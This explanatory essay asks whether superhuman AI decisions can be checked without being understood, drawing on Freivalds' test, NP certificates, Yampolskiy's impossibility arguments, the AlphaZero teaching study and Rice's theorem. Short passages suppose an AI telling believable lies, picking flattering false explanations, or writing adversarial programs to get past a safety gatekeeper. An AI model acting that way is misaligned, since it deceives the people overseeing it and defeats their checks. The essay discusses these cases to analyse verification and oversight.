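# Whether a superhuman AI's answers can be checked without being understood

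## What it means to produce, check, explain and understand an answer

Checking superhuman AI is a problem in both AI safety and computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work different problems take. The central question is whether anyone can confirm that an AI's decision is right if no person can follow how the AI reached it. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) argued that advanced AIs could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations they did get. Whether such decisions would also be impossible to check is a separate question, and keeping the two apart requires some care with the words "produce", "check", "explain" and "understand".

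To produce an answer is to come up with it, by any method. To check it is to establish, with a stated degree of confidence, that it meets the requirement. To explain it is to give an account of how it came about or why it holds. An explanation can fail because it is inaccurate, or because it is too long or too strange for its audience. To understand an answer is to grasp an account of it well enough to use that account, for instance to say what would change if the problem were slightly different.

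In a school exercise the four usually go together, since a pupil who can solve a problem can generally check the result and say why it is right. But an answer can also be produced and checked without an explanation of how it was found. On 3 September 2026 an engineer named Eric Lu posted a 130-digit number on the social network X, followed by the words "divides RSA-260". RSA-260 is a 260-digit product of two large primes, as *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) explains. It came from a list of challenge numbers that the company RSA published in 1991, and nobody had publicly factored it before. Lu said almost nothing about the method beyond a remark, perhaps a joke, about paper and pencil. Yet *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* (Hall) points out that anyone can confirm the result by dividing RSA-260 by Lu's number.

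Students of differential equations are in a similar position. The note *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* observes that their courses teach solution techniques without justifying them. A student can still check a solution by substituting it into the equation.

An explanation can also exist in full without anyone understanding it. An AI-assisted formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026, has about 17 million lines. It passed every machine check while Rubinstein was still drafting a readable version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People can understand an explanation even when the answer is wrong, as happens when someone follows a persuasive argument to a false conclusion.

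### A worked example: Freivalds' test

In the late 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a matrix product with far less computation than it takes to compute one. A matrix is a grid of numbers. If A and B are matrices with n rows and n columns, the schoolbook method finds each entry of their product by multiplying the entries of a row of A and a column of B pair by pair and adding up the results. This takes n multiplications for each of the product's n² entries, or n³ in all. For n = 10,000, that is a trillion multiplications.

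*Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2023) describes a situation in which the test is useful. Alice needs the product AB but has only a weak computer, so she sends A and B to Bob, who has a strong one, and later receives a matrix C. In the paper, Bob is honest but a noisy channel may have corrupted his message. The test works just as well if Bob is careless or lying. Complexity theorists call Bob the prover, who supplies an answer and any evidence for it and does not need to be trusted. Alice is the verifier, usually the weaker party, who accepts or rejects the claim.

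Alice proceeds as follows.

1. She tosses a coin n times and writes the results down as a column r of zeros and ones.
2. She multiplies B by r, which gives another column of n numbers, and then multiplies A by that column. The result is A(Br).
3. She multiplies C by r.
4. She compares the two columns. If they differ anywhere, she rejects C. If they agree, C has passed one test.

Alice saves steps by multiplying B by r first, then multiplying A by the result. Since A(Br) equals (AB)r, this gives her the true product times r without computing the true product itself. Multiplying a matrix by a single column takes about n² steps, and she does this three times. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) gives the same count. For n = 10,000, one test takes about 3 × 10⁸ steps, compared with 10¹² for the schoolbook product.

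For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (0, 1) and (1, 1). Their product has the rows (2, 3) and (4, 7). Suppose Bob returns a matrix C with the rows (2, 3) and (4, 8), which has one wrong entry. If Alice draws r = (0, 1), she finds A(Br) = (3, 7) and Cr = (3, 8), so she rejects his answer. If she draws r = (1, 0), both sides equal (2, 4) and she misses the error, because the zero in r multiplies the column that contains it. Two of the four possible choices of r expose the error.

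No wrong matrix, whatever its size, passes the test with probability greater than 1/2. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has at least one nonzero entry d, in row i and column j. The test misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero, including the i-th. Once every coin toss except the j-th is fixed, the i-th entry of Dr is some number s if the j-th toss gives 0, and s + d if it gives 1. Since d is not zero, at most one of these values can be zero. So however the other tosses fall, at least one of the two outcomes of the j-th toss catches the error, and a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2. *A Simplified Proof For The Application Of Freivalds' Technique* (2009) proves the same bound in a slightly different way.

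Alice can reduce the one-in-two chance of missing an error by repeating the test with fresh coin tosses. A wrong matrix passes 20 independent tests with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or less than one in a million. The 20 tests take about 6 × 10⁹ steps in total, under one per cent of the number needed for the schoolbook product.

Two properties that recur throughout the subject make this procedure reliable. Completeness means that a prover can get the verifier to accept a true claim. Here this always holds, because a correct C passes for every r. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does. The soundness of Freivalds' test depends on Bob committing to C before Alice tosses her coins. If he knew in advance that she would draw r = (1, 0), he could put any numbers in the second column of C without affecting the result. Randomness is hard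 to avoid here. Bennett and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers had long sought, without success, a check that needs no coin tosses and is about as fast for all matrices.

Alice learns nothing about how Bob computed C. He may have used the schoolbook method, the faster one that Volker Strassen found in 1969, or a procedure that no human has ever thought of. Her steps and the bound on her error are the same in each case. If she rejects C, she still does not know the correct product.

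For large enough matrices, checking also takes fewer steps than producing even if the product is computed by the fastest possible method. Until recently many researchers expected that someone would eventually multiply matrices in not much more than n² steps, which would have nearly eliminated the difference. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the best achievable growth rate is n to the power 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that the result also sets a minimum for every size, equal to half of n to the power 9/4 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000 this minimum is 5 × 10⁸, which is more than one test requires but less than 20 tests require. The guaranteed advantage is therefore small at that size, but it grows without limit as the matrices get larger.

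### Certificates and the class NP

Alice can check the matrix product C without supporting evidence, but for other answers a prover often has to supply some. For example, a prover who claims that a large number is not prime can supply a factor, and the verifier can then confirm the claim with one division. Evidence that lets a verifier confirm an answer with less work than it would take to find the answer is called a certificate.

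NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a verifier can check in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Factoring belongs to NP when phrased as a yes-or-no question, such as "does this number have a factor greater than 1 and smaller than k?"

Producing an answer can take far more work than checking it. On 19 September 2026 Stephen Weis used Anthropic's model Claude to factor RSA-896, another of the challenge numbers, which has 270 digits. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis had Claude adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors, and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the equivalent of some 1,100 processors running continuously for those ten days. Weis (2026) lists both factors in *RSA-896*, and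 a laptop can multiply them in an instant. A reader can begin the check by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, the product of those endings is 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391.

Membership in NP guarantees certificates only for the answer "yes". We can show that a problem has a solution by exhibiting one, but to show that it has none we must somehow rule out every candidate. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* notes that certificates for such negative claims sometimes exist. Primality is a negative claim, since a prime number has no smaller factor except 1, and mathematicians know how to write short certificates for it. Some optimisation methods also produce, along with a solution, a certificate that no better one exists, so a phone can confirm what a large computer found.

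The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP problem, the most famous open question in the field, is whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most experts believe that solving is sometimes much harder. Nobody has proved this, although AI systems have come closer. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, then put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96 per cent. He had earlier lowered it from 97 to 95 after the two companies refuted a stronger conjecture about how much time such problems require.

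Factoring illustrates certificates well, but nobody has proved that it is hard. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not settle the question. Shor's algorithm is a fast method, but it needs a quantum computer that nobody has yet built. In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had found a fast method for ordinary computers. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) noted the absence of evidence. In *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*, Constantin (2026) reported that the MIT cryptographer Yael Tauman Kalai thinks Anthropic's unreleased result will not threaten today's encryption. A fast method for ordinary computers would break a good deal of internet security, but a factor would still be a valid certificate that could be confirmed by division. The difference in difficulty between finding a factor and checking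 it would be smaller.

### Four things one may want to check

Both of these examples have a precise statement of what counts as correct, but many things people want to check do not. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to draw up the monthly rota for its nurses, and an outside company runs the system on its own computers. The hospital's managers may want to check four different things.

A hospital that gets a nursing rota from an AI may want to know whether every ward has cover on every shift and no nurse works two nights in a row. These rules form a specification, a precise statement of what counts as a correct answer. A short program can check the rota against them, however the AI produced it. Programs can check matrix products, the factors of a number and formal proofs in the same way. But the check covers only what is in the specification, so a rota can pass while violating a rule that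 nobody thought to write down.

They may also want to know whether the rota is fair. No program can check this, because there is no agreed formula for fairness. The standard is what sensible people would say after looking at the case carefully, so checking means getting their judgment or a good prediction of it. Much of what people hope to get from advanced AI has to be checked in this way, including medical advice, summaries of evidence and policy recommendations.

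A third concern is whether the company actually ran the model the hospital is paying for, on the data the hospital sent, or quietly substituted a cheaper one. The managers then want to check that a machine carried out a given computation correctly. Freivalds' test is useful again here because language models spend much of their running time multiplying matrices. *Maverick* (2026), a scheme for delegating a model's computation privately to another machine, builds on a version of the test that draws the entries of r from a large finite set of numbers instead of from 0 and 1. A wrong product then passes a single test with probability at most one divided by the size of that set. For a matrix times a single column, though, the check takes about as much computation as the multiplication itself. A successful check also shows only that the machine ran the model faithfully, and the rota will still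 be bad if the model is bad.

Finally, the managers may want to know how the system will behave next year, during an epidemic, or once it also controls the payroll. They would then be checking the system rather than any one of its answers. Even a thorough examination of this month's rota cannot show how the system will behave in situations that have not arisen yet and that nobody has listed. Someone would also have to define acceptable conduct in those situations precisely.

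Yampolskiy and those who share his view hold that people will be unable to understand or verify superhuman AI, and so will have no good grounds for trusting it. Complexity theorists can reply with certificates and interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a far stronger prover and catches false claims without understanding how the prover works. Critics accept the theorems but doubt that they apply to the cases that matter most, where correctness depends on human judgment or the question is how a system will behave in the future.

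## The argument that superhuman decisions cannot be explained to people

In his 2019 paper, Yampolskiy claims that it is impossible to explain certain decisions of an intelligent system in a way that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". He calls this unexplainability. He also claims that, for certain decisions, no human can completely understand a fully accurate explanation, which he calls incomprehensibility.

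The word "certain" makes both claims modest. A single decision that nobody could explain would make unexplainability true. Yampolskiy accepts that people can explain and understand a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and he is mainly concerned with a superintelligent AI acting in new and unrestricted domains. But by the end of the paper he makes a far stronger claim, that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable.

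### The mortgage example

Yampolskiy imagines a lender that uses a neural network, a program that combines its inputs using numerical weights learned from data. The network takes 100 facts about each applicant and outputs yes or no. If the lender hands over all the facts and weights, the applicant gets a copy of the model but learns nothing useful. If the lender cites only the one or two most important facts, it leaves out the others that contributed. Yampolskiy counts this short explanation as inaccurate because the network might have given a different answer based on those facts alone.

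But a short explanation can be exactly true if it states what settled the outcome. Suppose the lender's model adds up points and approves anyone with at least 30. Ninety-eight of the facts each add between zero and half a point, so together they add at most 49. A recent default subtracts 15 points, and debts larger than a year's income subtract 10. An applicant with both can't score more than 24, whatever the other 98 facts are, so the default and the debts fully explain the refusal.

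In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) study explanations of this kind, called sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason is a set of input features whose values guarantee the model's prediction, whatever values the other features take. Some decisions have no short sufficient reason. For example, suppose an applicant with neither mark is narrowly approved by the invented model above, with 31 points. A sufficient reason for the approval has to list at least 62 facts: the absence of the two marks, plus at least 60 small contributions that add up to 30.

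A sufficient reason for a neural network's prediction is a set of input features that is enough to keep the prediction the same when the other features change. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest such set is intractable in general, and that even approximating it is hard. So they train networks to produce a short reason along with each prediction, which encourages the reasons to be sufficient but doesn't guarantee it. Checking a proposed reason can be much easier than finding one. In the simplest version, the checker sets the other features to default values, runs the model again and sees whether the prediction changes. A stricter version requires the prediction to stay the same for every value the other features could take within some range, which can also be very hard to confirm.

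Lenders may not need an opaque model. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) discusses a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, with 23 features that each have a plain meaning. On data like this, most methods perform almost equally well, including those that produce models people can read in full. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes a framework that also gives a short explanation for each lending decision. The same may not hold for systems that work from raw text or images, where a single input means little. Yampolskiy worries mostly about such systems, which may weigh billions of factors.

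### Explanation as compression

Yampolskiy also makes a more general argument that treats explanation as lossless compression, which shortens data so that the original can be recovered exactly. A useful explanation, he reasons, has to be simpler than the whole model while keeping all the information relevant to the decision. One can encode any decision, together with the model and data behind it, as a whole number. Some numbers have no shorter description, so he concludes that some decisions have no exact explanation simpler than the model.

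The mathematical part of the argument relies on counting. There are eight strings of three bits (zeros and ones) but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one, so no scheme can give each of the eight its own shorter code. In general, there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and only 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 strings that are at least k bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ⁻¹ can be shortened by k bits or more. For example, fewer than one in 1,024 can be shortened by 11 bits or more.

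The count is correct, but it covers all possible strings, and an AI's decisions are not a random sample of those. AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. A fairly short program containing the rules of chess, the training procedure and the seed of the random-number generator could in principle reproduce the whole trained network, so AlphaZero's weights are highly compressible in the sense the counting argument uses. But having that short program would not help anyone understand one of AlphaZero's moves. Yampolskiy's own literature review quotes a remark that this kind of measure captures the amount of information, not how hard it is to understand.

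The argument also assumes that a reason for one decision has to encode the whole model. The refused applicant's two-fact reason does not.

Two later papers make the compression argument more rigorous. Both use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function that stands in for the model. He proves that if the explanation's shortest program is appreciably shorter than the model's, the two must disagree on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the model, which is impossible because it is shorter than the model's shortest program. The theorem guarantees only one disagreement, which might concern an application nobody will ever submit. It also concerns explanations of the entire model, whereas an applicant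 usually wants a reason for one refusal.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in how well the AI performs. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is short enough for people to interpret, and the explanation is completely faithful. "Completely faithful" means that one can calculate from the explanation, as precisely as one likes, how probable each possible output is. Leaving out some small correction terms, their inequality for an input x and a correct output y is:

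−log Q(y | x) + length of the explanation in bits ≥ C(y | x)

Q(y | x) is the probability that the AI gives the output y, so the first term is small when the AI performs well. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. The inequality holds because someone with a faithful explanation can reconstruct the AI's probabilities from it, and a short additional code then picks out y. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces y from x, so their combined length is at least C(y | x).

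The inequality can rule out short explanations when y is a long essay or an image, because C(y | x) can then be large. When y is "yes" or "no", a tiny program can print either word, so the inequality allows a very short explanation. A completely faithful explanation of how the model treats one applicant could be "it refuses with probability 0.99", but that would not give the applicant a reason.

Suzuki and Wang take the complexity of the environment as a premise and acknowledge that there is little hope of calculating it in practice. Their practical conclusion is milder than Yampolskiy's. They recommend explaining the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for a given use, and designing regulation on the assumption that explanations will be incomplete. Yampolskiy considers limiting the AI to decisions it can explain, but he rejects this because the AI would no longer make the best decisions.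 The loss in decision quality depends on the task and seems to be very small on the FICO data.

### Explanation as proof

Yampolskiy bases his argument for incomprehensibility on the idea that a perfect explanation of a decision is a proof that it is correct. A chess program could explain why it gave up its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. Proofs can be arbitrarily long and complex, so explanations would have the same known limits as proofs, and some would be too long for anyone to read and check. He adds that any neural network could be rewritten as an enormous tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand.

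If an explanation is a proof, though, people can check it without understanding it. In a forced mate in 12, Black replies 11 times, so if Black has three legal replies each time, the proof has to cover 3¹¹ = 177,147 lines of play. A simple program that implements only the rules of chess can confirm that every line ends in checkmate. Its user then knows that the sacrifice wins but may not know why. Proof checkers likewise let people verify mathematical proofs they may not understand.

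Most superhuman decisions don't come with a proof. AlphaZero, for example, usually picks a move by looking ahead along a sample of continuations and estimating which positions are promising. In such cases the AI has no proof to give, even to another AI. Its grounds for the move are weaker than a proof, and the known limits of proofs don't show whether people could follow those grounds.

Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent formal system with a checkable list of axioms leaves some true statements unprovable if it is strong enough for basic arithmetic. He maps AI decisions onto conjectures about the natural numbers and explanations onto proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. But he concedes that this mapping need not preserve the meaning of the decisions, and without that the conclusion doesn't follow. Numbering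 a hospital's patients and pairing them with unprovable statements wouldn't make any diagnosis harder to explain. For any finished decision, a complete record of the run also proves that the program produced this output from this input, although there may be no proof that the decision was the best one available.

Yampolskiy later co-wrote *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), which lists dozens of impossibility results and marks whether each has a proof. It marks his claims of unexplainability and incomprehensibility as not proved. It also notes that the 2019 arguments equate explanation with proof, and that the 2019 paper does not define what accuracy is measured against. It marks a related theorem by the computer scientist Charlesworth as proved. That theorem rules out certain kinds of self-comprehension, where comprehending a system means producing correct proofs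 about it. Yampolskiy had inferred from it that a system which does not comprehend itself could not explain itself. That conclusion is much broader than the theorem supports, because giving a reason for one decision does not require full knowledge of oneself.

The survey also observes that the 2019 paper defines understanding only vaguely, as proof-checking. Under that definition, anyone with a proof checker can "understand" enormously long proofs, so incomprehensibility is much less of a threat. If understanding instead means grasping why something is true, incomprehensibility may well be common, but it doesn't stop anyone from checking.

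### The gap in intelligence and memory

Yampolskiy also makes a less formal argument for incomprehensibility, based on differences in ability. Universities test applicants because some subjects require a certain level of ability, and adults give small children simplified or false accounts of where babies come from. He thinks the gap between a superintelligence and an adult human may be larger than the gaps in these examples. He predicts that people will be unable to understand concepts that require an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high, and he expects the practical limit to be lower. He adds that a machine could hold a trillion items in short-term memory, compared with about seven for a person.

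The figure of 250 is hard to interpret, because IQ tests compare people with one another and do not measure how difficult a concept is. The limit of seven items is real, but people get around it by writing things down and by naming a group of items so they can treat it as one. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), Yampolskiy agreed that people can do better with tools, but still expected significant differences to remain. He also granted in the 2019 paper that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than creating it. People may therefore be able to follow ideas they could never have found themselves.

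Researchers can partly test how far superhuman decisions can be explained to people, and the best-known test used AlphaZero. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in its internal activity, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, then looked for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

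The study worked as follows.

1. The researchers compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it rated lower. From each comparison they computed a pattern in the network's internal activity that separated the two. Each pattern was a candidate concept.
2. They checked whether a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero could learn a candidate from example positions and apply it to new ones. The selection at this stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
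3. To look for novelty, they kept only candidates that fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's own games better than those in human games. This removed another 27.1 per cent of what was left.
4. Each grandmaster tried to solve a set of puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers gave no names or descriptions of the concepts.

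All four grandmasters improved. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. The largest individual gain was from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the smallest was from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Performance rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further up the board, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour draws the pawn forward and weakens the black king's defences, so it isn't the waste of time it appears to be. Four moves later, White can sacrifice the queen and come out ahead, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. Someone who sees this can say what would change if the position were slightly different, which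 is a good sign of understanding.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. No comparison group attempted both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the gain may have come from easier puzzles in the second set or from a general readiness to look for strange moves. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The researchers also had trouble saying exactly what the examples of a concept had in common, so the grandmasters may have learned to find the moves without being able to state the idea behind them. Because of the filtering, the results don't show what share of AlphaZero's decisions people could learn to follow.

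In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) described the program's knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". Evidence from four players and 13 concepts is too limited to support that claim. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) calls the concepts "alien, but learnable", and argues that people will need new words to understand AI systems. The chess study does show that a program can be much stronger than human players and still have some ideas they can learn. It doesn't show whether they could learn all of them, and chess, with its fixed rules, is very different from the unrestricted domains Yampolskiy has in mind.

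There is also some evidence from Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated a top professional in 2016. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This measure, which they call tension, was fairly stable until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. Since 2016, professionals have played positions closer to those of a strong Go engine than their predecessors did.

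Cerioli and colleagues observed games but did not run a teaching experiment. The rise began years before AlphaGo, around when weaker programs started to improve, and players can copy a style without knowing why it works. Human error rates increase through the late middlegame, while error rates for the engines in the study seem to stay low. People have apparently learned to enter more complex positions, but they still handle them less well than the engines do.

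### Believable but false explanations

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that newer models can justify their actions in English, which could make it easier to learn from them. But these justifications may be false. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could use its knowledge of human psychology to tell people highly believable lies. He is surprised that some researchers propose debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. People also give false accounts of themselves without meaning to. In experiments, patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated often made up reasons for what they had just done.

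Brcic and Yampolskiy sketch a proof of a related result. Many simple explanations fit any given decision, and someone without a full record of the computation can't tell which is true. A dishonest decision-maker can pick the most flattering one, and the better it can predict its audience, the more it gains. For example, a lender's model might refuse people because of where they live, while the lender cites their short credit history.

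The sketch assumes that the audience can only read the explanation and compare it with the decision. An inspector with access to the model could also, for example, lengthen the applicant's credit history and run the model again. If the application is still refused, the short history did not make the difference. In other cases the explanation hardly matters. Eric Lu's number would still divide RSA-260 even if he had lied about how he found it. The danger is greatest when an explanation is the main evidence that a decision is right, as it may be for a policy recommendation. Yampolskiy's warning is serious in such cases, and it does not depend on any of his impossibility claims.

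### From "cannot be explained" to "cannot be checked"

Yampolskiy has held to his position since 2019. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, he said he thought people could not cross the gap between themselves and a superintelligence. The host objected that parents give children simplified explanations and still act in their interest. Yampolskiy agreed that a much smarter system might be a good adviser, but said that anyone who relied on it like this would have surrendered control. He also allowed that a lack of understanding alone might not matter so much if the outcomes were good, but he is concerned that people would also be unable to predict or control such systems. His 2024 book is titled *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*.

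The 2019 paper ends by warning about treating an AI as an oracle, a source whose answers people accept without seeing how it reached them. Yampolskiy writes that if people get used to this, they won't be able to tell when the answers become wrong or manipulative. His arguments about compression, proof and intelligence don't establish this. In Freivalds' test, Alice can make her chance of missing an error as small as she likes without any explanation of how Bob computed his matrix. The warning holds only if people can't test an answer without understanding an explanation of it. The paper doesn't argue for this premise, though it cites Yampolskiy's earlier work on unverifiability, which argues that every verifier would itself need a verifier.

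## The argument that highly capable AI cannot be verified

Yampolskiy's earlier work does not depend on explanation. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) argued that nobody can verify a proof, a program or an AI system with complete certainty, however well they understand it. Others have since reached similar conclusions from theorems about the limits of computation. These arguments threaten the complexity theorists' reply more directly, because that reply relies on checking in place of understanding.

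### The regress of verifiers

Verifiers, whether people or machines, make mistakes, so each one needs another to check it. Each check can raise confidence, but none brings it to 100 per cent. A program could check itself, but if it is faulty, it might wrongly report that it isn't. Yampolskiy adds that the chain typically ends with a single human being, whose inner workings nobody can currently verify. He argues that the conclusion extends to AI because an AI can itself serve as a verifier.

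The regress rules out certainty, but it applies to a sum done on a pocket calculator as much as to a verdict on a superintelligence, and it doesn't get longer as the system being checked becomes more capable. Alice's program for Freivalds' test has a few lines, and they are the same whether Bob is a student or a superhuman AI. A more capable Bob might be better at finding and exploiting a bug in those lines, which is a reason to keep verifiers small and to use several that different people wrote independently.

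Yampolskiy also makes a large concession in the 2016 paper. He says mechanical proof checkers can verify proofs too long for people to survey or too complex for them to comprehend, and reports that these checkers are believed to be more accurate than human mathematicians. He also expects probabilistic methods to provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". Brcic and Yampolskiy agree that probabilistic guarantees are attainable even though perfect ones are not. They add that nobody knows the axioms of the physical world, which is a further source of doubt. A proof about a program, for example, assumes that the chip works as intended.

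Yampolskiy quotes Gerwin Klein, a specialist in software verification, as saying that nobody can verify the safety of a system capable of truly unexpected behaviour, because nobody knows what it will do. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* also uses theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that sufficiently expressive AI systems will be unpredictable. But a system can be unpredictable in some respects and verifiable in others. AlphaZero's moves surprised world champions, yet it chooses only from a list of legal moves, so its developers could prove that it will never make an illegal one.

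### Rice's theorem

The more technical arguments come from computability theory, which studies what algorithms can do with unlimited time and memory. They start from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this in every case. Suppose that a program H could. Then someone could write a program G that takes a program's code as input and uses H to find out whether that program halts when run on its own code. G loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "does not halt". When G runs on its own code, H's output about G is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

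In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost everything one might want to know about a program's behaviour. Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which are easy to check.

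The proof shows that a universal test for safety would solve the halting problem. Assume that a program that runs forever without doing anything counts as safe, and let U be an unsafe program. The following procedure would then determine whether a program M halts on an input w.

1. Write a new program N. Whatever input N receives, it first runs M on w internally, with no outside effects. If that run ever ends, N goes on to behave exactly like U.
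2. Apply the safety test to N. If M never halts on w, N does nothing forever, so it is safe. If M does halt, N behaves like U, so it is unsafe.
3. Read off the answer. "Unsafe" means that M halts on w, and "safe" means that it does not.

No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so the safety test cannot exist. If doing nothing forever counts as unsafe, perhaps because a safe system has to answer requests, the same argument works after replacing U with a safe program and swapping the two answers.

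*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example that needs no artificial construction. A program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is short and easy to read, but the safe will stay closed forever only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when the paper appeared in November 2026. Pérez-Acle ran the program for a million steps and the safe stayed closed, but this doesn't prove that it always will.

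As with problems in NP, one answer is easier to certify than the other. If a program opens the safe, the number of steps it takes to do so is a certificate, which anyone can check by running the program for that long. Proofs can certify some programs that never open the safe, but Pérez-Acle shows that no sound system of checkable certificates covers all such programs. The requirement that a program eventually answer every request is even harder to certify, because no such system covers either all the programs that comply or all those that don't.

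Several authors have applied these results to AI. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* recounts a 2021 argument by Alfonseca and colleagues that a superintelligence could run any program, so deciding whether it will ever harm people is at least as hard as the halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches the most sweeping conclusion, that no algorithm for certifying the safety of highly expressive AI systems can be infallible (never certifying an unsafe system), complete (certifying every safe one) and tractable (doing so in a reasonable time) all at once.

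### All programs and one chosen program

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for all programs, but a proof about one particular program may still be possible. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) warns against treating the theorem as a result about particular functions. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, is pessimistic about guarantees for AI in open-ended use, but grants that such impossibility results are worst-case and that some restricted systems may be easy to verify. For example, anyone who reads a ten-line program that adds two numbers can see that it will never open a safe, whatever numbers it receives, because it has no instruction for doing so.

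Pérez-Acle measured how often the difficulty arises in 2.2 million randomly generated programs. About 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps was enough to expose every unsafe one whose status could be settled. In a separate test of all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions, methods that never wrongly certify a program could certify 98.2 per cent for safety. Pérez-Acle concludes that hard cases are "adversarial rather than typical". This is only mildly reassuring, since random programs are not much like AI systems, and an AI trying to get past a gatekeeper might well write adversarial programs.

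A gatekeeper can refuse any program it cannot certify as harmless. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for a proof, by the gatekeeper's own rules, that it is harmless, and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rules are sound, no such proof exists, so the program searches forever and never opens the safe. It is therefore harmless, but the gatekeeper can never certify it, even though it is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's own code. The gatekeeper loses nothing of value by refusing this program, because it does nothing except search.

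Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, is a general method for refusing programs that come without a proof of safety. The owner of a computer publishes a safety policy, such as a list of the parts of memory that outside programs may read or change. Anyone who wants to run a program on the machine must supply a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The computer checks the proof mechanically and runs the program only if the proof is valid. The owner does not need to trust the programmer or understand how the program works. The programmer does the hard part, which is finding the proof.

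Undecidability is not a problem here, because a gatekeeper does not have to admit every safe program. Pérez-Acle points out that it only needs a checkable set that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. Linux already does something similar for small extensions called eBPF programs, which it admits only if a built-in verifier can prove them safe. Such a gatekeeper gives up completeness, one of Gumbau Mezquita's three requirements, and meets the other two.

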